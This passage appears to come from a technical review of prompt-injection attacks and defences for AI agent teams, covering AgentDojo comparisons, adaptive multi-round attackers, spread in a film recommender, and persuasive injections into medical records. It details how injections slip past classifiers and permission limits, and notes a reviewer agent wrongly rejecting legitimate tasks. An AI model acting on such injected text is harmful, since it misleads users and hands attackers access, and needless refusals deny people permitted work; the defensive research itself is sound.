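Other defences narrow permissions each time an agent delegates a task. *DelegateGuard* (2026) traces the problem to subtasks that inherit more authority than they need and keep it too long, and ties permissions to each subtask's purpose. The paper does not claim to solve prompt injection. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a similar system that also checks each request against earlier actions, so that several permitted steps can't add up to a forbidden result. The check took 0.24 milliseconds or less in 99% of cases, but the task completion rate on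 AgentDojo fell by 8.6 and 13.9 points in the two settings tested.

### Classifiers and architectural limits compared

Wen and colleagues tested both kinds of defence on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. Theirs is the most direct comparison available, although one of the defences is their own. ProtectAI and PIGuard are classifiers, and Progent is a policy engine for tool permissions.

| Defence | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed | User tasks completed under attack |
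|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.66% | 63.54% | 48.27% |
| ProtectAI | 6.84% | 40.64% | 23.98% |
| PIGuard | 0.85% | 43.33% | 16.38% |
| Progent | 7.17% | 63.42% | 47.04% |
| CaMeL | 0.00% | 29.97% | 33.39% |
| AgentSys | 0.78% | 64.36% | 52.87% |

Comparing the two approaches requires measuring how much work the agents finish as well as how many attacks succeed. PIGuard stopped almost as many attacks as AgentSys, but agents using it finished far less of their work. CaMeL stopped every attack, but agents using it finished even less than those using PIGuard, though the loss would probably be smaller with newer models.

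A classifier has to recognise hostile text, and an attacker can keep rewording that text until it passes. Architectural limits depend instead on someone correctly specifying which tools each role needs, which sources to trust and which routes information may take. Rewording a message can't give an agent a permission it lacks, but if the policy mistakenly allows a harmful action, an attacker can exploit that without disguising the message. The two approaches overlap, because AgentSys, SafeFlow and the boundary checks in the six-agent team all include a model that judges text.

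*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* finds that existing methods of tracking information are often too slow for agents that must respond quickly. The rule checks themselves are fast, averaging under six milliseconds in SEAgent. Most of the overhead comes from additional model calls. Strong guard models need these too, so the two approaches differ less in overhead than one might expect. A classifier is much easier to install, however, because it needs no map of the team's tools and routes.

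When a classifier misses an attack, the agent can do anything its permissions allow. Architectural limits reduce that damage but can also block legitimate work. In Safin and colleagues' tests, a forged approval in a document caused no unsafe actions, but it led the reviewer to reject 49.1% of legitimate tasks. Adding a filter model that removed such claims before the reviewer saw the text cut that rate to 7.4%.

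Architectural limits are weakest when an attacker supplies a false value where the system permits a value. Ji and colleagues showed this with CaMeL in a smart home. The owner asked the agent to give her daughter access to the house, using the ID in a recent message. An injection in the message supplied the attacker's ID instead, and the agent followed its plan and gave the attacker access. *APPA* (2026) describes another system that restricts what a helper agent can return, and acknowledges that a malicious helper "can still select an allowed false value".

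The museum team's wrong closing day is another such value. The tests of AgentSys, SEAgent, SafeFlow and multi-CaMeL mostly measure harmful actions, not wrong answers that agents adopt from one another. They also give no round-by-round rates to compare with those of the graph detectors.

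## July to October 2026: persistent attackers and other kinds of system

Most of the defences described so far faced attacks that the experimenters had written in advance, and most graph detectors protected teams of interchangeable agents answering questions. Three studies from the second half of 2026 changed these conditions. One let the attacker keep trying, another applied graph detectors to a film recommender, and the third injected text into the patient records that teams of medical agents read.

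### Fifteen attempts on a defender that forgets

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li), presented at ICML in July, had language models attack one another in 21 scenarios. In each scenario, the defender has a job that involves reading outside content, such as summarising emails, reviewing code or deciding whether a conference should accept a paper. Code checks the output for one specific failure, such as accepting a paper whose scores are too low. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models, including itself, five times per scenario, for a total of 945 battles.

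A battle lasts up to 15 rounds. In each round, the attacker reads the defender's earlier replies and writes a new text. The defender starts each round with no memory of earlier ones. The table shows the share of battles that attackers had won against each defender by a given round.

| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
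| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

A test that stopped after one round would have made all three models look almost perfectly safe. The failure rates were still rising at round 15, so a longer battle would probably have produced more failures.

Extra attempts alone don't explain the rise. If every text had the same 0.3% chance of success as the opening one, attackers would have won about 4.7% of the battles, less than half the actual figure. The 0.3% is based on only three successes, but a separate experiment supports this conclusion. Attackers won 13 of 36 battles when they could read the earlier replies and none when they couldn't. A third party who hides text in a web page often can't see how the agent responds, and would probably do worse than attackers who can.

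The rates also depend on what counts as a failure. For the same set of battles over 15 rounds, the conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives 8.3% to 19.0%, while the table gives 7.9% to 16.8%. Under a third scoring rule, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 tied at 5.4%. The large difference between one round and 15 is therefore better supported than the ranking of the models.

Attacks found against one model often failed on another. When the experimenters replayed 62 successful sequences of texts, the sequences worked in 67% of trials on the model they had originally succeeded against, but in only 12% on the other two. A model can therefore look safe when tested on a fixed list of attacks because the attacks were found against other models.

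### Repeated attempts are not spread

A round in *Adaptive Adversaries* is one attempt on one agent. No agent passes anything to another, and the defender keeps no memory of earlier texts, so an attack can't build up inside the system. The success rate is the share of battles in which the defender has failed at least once so far, so it can never fall. The standard test instead measures the share of agents that are wrong in a given round, which falls when agents recover.

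In the museum team, an attacker can make repeated attempts by rewriting a false notice until the web reader believes it. The claim then spreads when the web reader passes it to the editor and the editor passes it to the writer. This spread needs no further effort from the attacker. In *VirusCascade*, for example, Hao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted a claim in one user agent of a recommender system for a single round, and 33.6% of users one step away adopted it, as did 25.8% of those two steps away and 6.7% of those further away.

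Repeated attempts affect how often an injection takes over its first agent, and spread determines how many more agents it takes over. Most graph-detector papers measure only the spread, because their attackers are in place from the start. The attackers' instructions are also fixed before the test and don't change when the detector catches an attacker. The papers' success rates therefore describe a first attempt to evade the detector, and *Adaptive Adversaries* suggests that later attempts would do better.

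*OpenEvoShield* comes closer to this by extending the standard question-answering test to 100 rounds. New variants of the attacks appear every five rounds from round 31, and unfamiliar types from round 71. But the attacks follow a timetable and do not respond to the defence. G-Safeguard, GUARDIAN and INFA-Guard train only on the first 30 rounds, while OpenEvoShield keeps learning from the correct labels throughout.

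Agents in a team usually remember earlier messages, unlike the defenders in these battles. In a smaller experiment with three scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 won 31 of 54 battles against defenders that started afresh and 17 of 54 against defenders that kept their history. Memory probably helps a defender notice that a rejected request has come back in another form. It doesn't always help, because an agent can also remember the attacker's claim and build on it.

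### One paragraph about where content comes from

The experimenters also added one paragraph about where content comes from to the defenders' prompt. In six scenarios with Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270 (41% to 26%).

The effect varied by scenario. In two scenarios where the injected text claimed an authority it didn't have, successful attacks fell from 23 to none. In the scenario where the defender can reveal another user's password, there were 18 successful attacks in 45 battles both with and without the paragraph. A reminder about sources helps when the model has mistaken an outsider for someone in charge, but not when it discloses a secret while answering what looks like an ordinary question.

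This is a better result than LLM Tagging achieved on its own in 2024, although on much newer models. The paragraph also seems to have little effect on helpfulness. In a pilot with harmless tasks, a judge rated 22 of 30 answers as helpful without it and 23 of 30 with it.

The software around a model can matter as much as its prompt. In an open competition, 21 entries defended the same small open model, gpt-oss-20b, with different prompts and code. Attack success ranged from 5.7% to 32.2% after the organisers excluded battles in which the defender's software had crashed. A model's measured attack success rate therefore depends partly on what its testers built around it.

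### Graph detectors in a film recommender

*Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* measures spread in a film recommender, a network very different from a question-answering team. The recommender has 100 user agents and 50, 100 or 200 film agents, all running on Qwen3-235B-A22B. In each turn, a user agent judges one, two or three films, then updates its memory of what it likes, and the film agents update their descriptions. A claim can therefore pass from one user agent to a film agent, and then to another user agent that has had no contact with the first.

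In the main attack, a quarter of the users and a quarter of the films carry an unusual, harmless concept that the experimenters can recognise. Attack success is the share of the other agents whose memory contains the concept, calculated separately for users and films. A model checks each memory for the concept, and the experimenters spot-checked its results by searching for the concept.

G-Safeguard needed a new graph and new labelled attacks. The experimenters replaced the part of BlindGuard that combines an agent's features with those of its neighbours and of the whole network. Agents in the question-answering teams have similar numbers of neighbours, but in the recommender, every user interacts with the same number of films per turn, while a popular film may interact with many users and an obscure one with hardly any.

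The table shows attack success rates with and without G-Safeguard, apparently measured at the end of a 40-turn run. The rates come from Hu (2026), the conference version of the study.

| Films judged per turn | Films in the catalogue | Users, no defence | Users, G-Safeguard | Films, no defence | Films, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 31.6% | 3.3% | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 32.2% | 5.9% | 62.5% | 47.4% |
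| 3 | 100 | 30.3% | 5.3% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 22.4% | 3.9% | 48.0% | 42.7% |
| 2 | 50 | 30.3% | 11.2% | 76.9% | 56.4% |

G-Safeguard protected the users well in every setting, but 43% to 60% of the uncompromised film agents still took up the concept. When users judged one film per turn, slightly more film agents were affected with the defence than without it. The difference was only two or three agents and may be chance, but the defence did not protect the film agents in that setting.

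A single rate for the whole network would hide this. With one film per turn, the average over users and films falls from 44.1% to 31.6%, which looks like a moderate improvement for everyone. In a team of specialised agents, a detector might protect most of them but fail to protect the most important one, and the standard test would not show this because it reports only such averages.

The study suggests why more contact doesn't always mean more infection. If *u* is the share of users that carry the concept, *f* the share of films, and *k* the number of films a user judges per turn, then:

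change in u = β (1 − u) [1 − (1 − f)ᵏ] − u [(1 − f) k γ + r]

The first part covers users that pick up the concept. The expression in square brackets is the chance of meeting at least one affected film, and β is how susceptible users are. The second part covers users that lose the concept through contact with unaffected films (at rate γ) or for other reasons (*r*).

With a quarter of the films affected, the chance that a user meets at least one affected film rises from 25% to 58% as *k* goes from one to three. But the expected number of unaffected films the user meets also rises, from 0.75 to 2.25. The two effects roughly cancel out if users recover mainly through contact. This fits the undefended users' rate, which is about 31% in the first three rows. The films' equation has the same form, yet their rate rose from 56.6% to 75.0%, so films must recover less through contact. The study calls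 its prediction formula, a simplified version of this model, an oversimplification because the formula's predictions matched some attacks and roles much better than others.

BlindGuard was less effective than G-Safeguard. It reduced spread moderately among users in most settings, but gave films little protection except in the smallest catalogue. The study suggests that films differ too much in how many users they meet for the detector to learn what is normal. Training without labels has the weakness of depending on the agents' model, and it may also require agents that occupy similar positions in the network.

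These results come from one set of film ratings, and the study did not test whether they would hold over repeated runs. It also did not measure whether the recommendations got worse when G-Safeguard cut agents off, and the attackers did not adapt to the detectors.

### When every agent reads the same injected text

In the recommender and in the standard test, most agents start with clean information. In October, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) released *The Model Knows Better*, a study of medical teams in which every agent reads the same patient record. They added one passage to the record that argued for a wrong answer to a question about treatment or diagnosis.

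The study used two existing systems. MDAgents rates how complicated a case is and assigns it to one agent or a team. In MedAgents, several specialist agents analyse a case and revise a joint report until they agree. The main test used 591 questions from MedQA, a collection based on US medical licensing exams, and eight published attacks. An attack succeeded if it changed a correct answer to the particular wrong answer the attacker wanted.

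| Model | Single model | MDAgents | MedAgents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28.7% | 26.8% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.2% | 60.9% | not run |

Collaboration helped somewhat in MedAgents and hardly at all in MDAgents with Qwen, and it did harm in MDAgents with Llama. A group can outvote a mistaken member only if the others disagree with it. In MDAgents teams with Llama, most agents agreed on a wrong answer for about one record in five without an attack. Under attack, they did so for almost two-thirds of records, and the wrong answer was nearly always the attacker's.

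The injection reaches every agent at once here, so it doesn't need to spread. Cutting links between agents would not remove it from any agent's input. Sakib and colleagues did not test graph detectors, but a detector that looks for outliers would probably fail, because the agents that resist the injection would be in the minority. In *NetSafe*, four sound agents in a dense team could correct one attacker, but this depended on the four having different input from the attacker.

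### Why detectors missed clinical language

Two of the eight attacks tell the model what to answer. The other six try to persuade it with text that resembles the opinions and recommendations clinicians write in real records. The next table shows the average attack success for each group against MDAgents with Llama. PromptArmor uses a language model to find and remove injected text, DataSentinel is a model trained to detect it, and Meta-SecAlign is a version of Llama trained to ignore instructions in untrusted data.

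| Defence | Text that instructs | Text that persuades |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 48.4% |
| Warning in the prompt | 98.2% | 48.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 73.6% | 48.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.0% | 48.4% |
| DataSentinel | 14.2% | 44.6% |
| PromptArmor | 2.3% | 31.1% |
| Sakib and colleagues' defence | 14.8% | 5.0% |

Prompt Guard 2 caught every instruction but had no effect on persuasion, because a note that recommends the wrong treatment has the same form as one that recommends the right treatment. PromptArmor did somewhat better against persuasion, but it flagged none of the misleading texts in two other medical benchmarks.

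This helps explain why injection classifiers' scores vary so much between benchmarks. Their scores depend on how many of the attacks contain an order. The altered agents in the standard test also persuade rather than give orders.

### Checking opinions against findings

Models can often recognise an unsupported claim that they didn't check while answering a question, and the defence relies on this. When a model had followed an injected passage, Sakib and colleagues asked it to judge that passage separately against the patient's symptoms and test results. It rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of cases.

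The defence makes that check a separate step, after the team has given its first answer:

1. A small model, Qwen3-4B, labels each sentence of the record as an observation, such as a symptom or a test result, or an interpretation, such as a diagnosis or a recommendation.
2. A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, checks whether any interpretation supports the team's answer or rules out an alternative. If none does, the answer stands.
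3. Otherwise, the larger model judges every interpretation using only the observations and its own medical knowledge. It doesn't see the team's answer.
4. Software deletes the interpretations that fail, and the team answers again from what remains.

In one example, a newborn had been exposed to HIV, and the correct recommendation was preventive treatment with zidovudine. An injected opinion changed MDAgents' answer to reassurance and follow-up. The check removed the injected opinion, which the findings didn't support, but kept a true statement that the mother's detectable viral load put the baby at high risk. MDAgents then recommended zidovudine again.

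The defence reduced the average success rate of the eight attacks on MedQA to between 3.7% and 7.4%, depending on the system and model. PromptArmor, the next best defence, left it at between 9.9% and 23.9%. Accuracy without an attack changed by no more than 0.4 points. The checks cost about $2 per 1,000 records.

Prompt Guard 2 and PromptArmor both stopped more of the direct instructions than this defence did, though Prompt Guard 2 does so by withholding an answer, and an attacker might also want the answer withheld. The study did not test using a classifier for instructions together with this check for opinions, though the two seem a natural combination.

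The defence must separate observations from interpretations, because otherwise the checking model treats the injected opinion as evidence for that same opinion. In a test on 100 questions, the injection written as a specialist team's opinion succeeded 33% to 40% of the time without this step, compared with 10% against the complete defence.

The main drawback of the defence is that the checking model removes true opinions it can't confirm, so it is least useful where the team most needs outside expertise. A true note supporting the right answer raised the accuracy of MDAgents with Qwen from 89% to 98%, but accuracy was only 93% with the defence. On the hardest question set, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, and the defence reduced it to 52%.

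The defence also accepts observations as given, so it can't catch an injected laboratory value. In the museum team, a closing day is a fact rather than an opinion drawn from other facts, so the labelling model would probably call "closed on Tuesdays" an observation, and nothing would check it.

Sakib and colleagues also tested a persistent attacker, which connects their study to *Adaptive Adversaries*. Another model started from one of two published attacks and rewrote the injected passage up to five times after seeing the team's answers. The table shows the results for MDAgents with Qwen. The persistent attacks were tested on 100 of the questions, so the comparison with the fixed attacks is approximate.

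| Starting attack | Fixed, no defence | Fixed, defended | Persistent, no defence | Persistent, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | 57.6% | 9.1% | 77% | 31% |
| Appeal to logic | 38.1% | 4.4% | 64% | 27% |

The defence prevented more than half of the persistent attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But it failed about three times as often as against the fixed instruction, and about six times as often as against the fixed appeal to logic. The attacker had only five rewrites and didn't know about the defence, so one that knew about it or had more rewrites might succeed more often.
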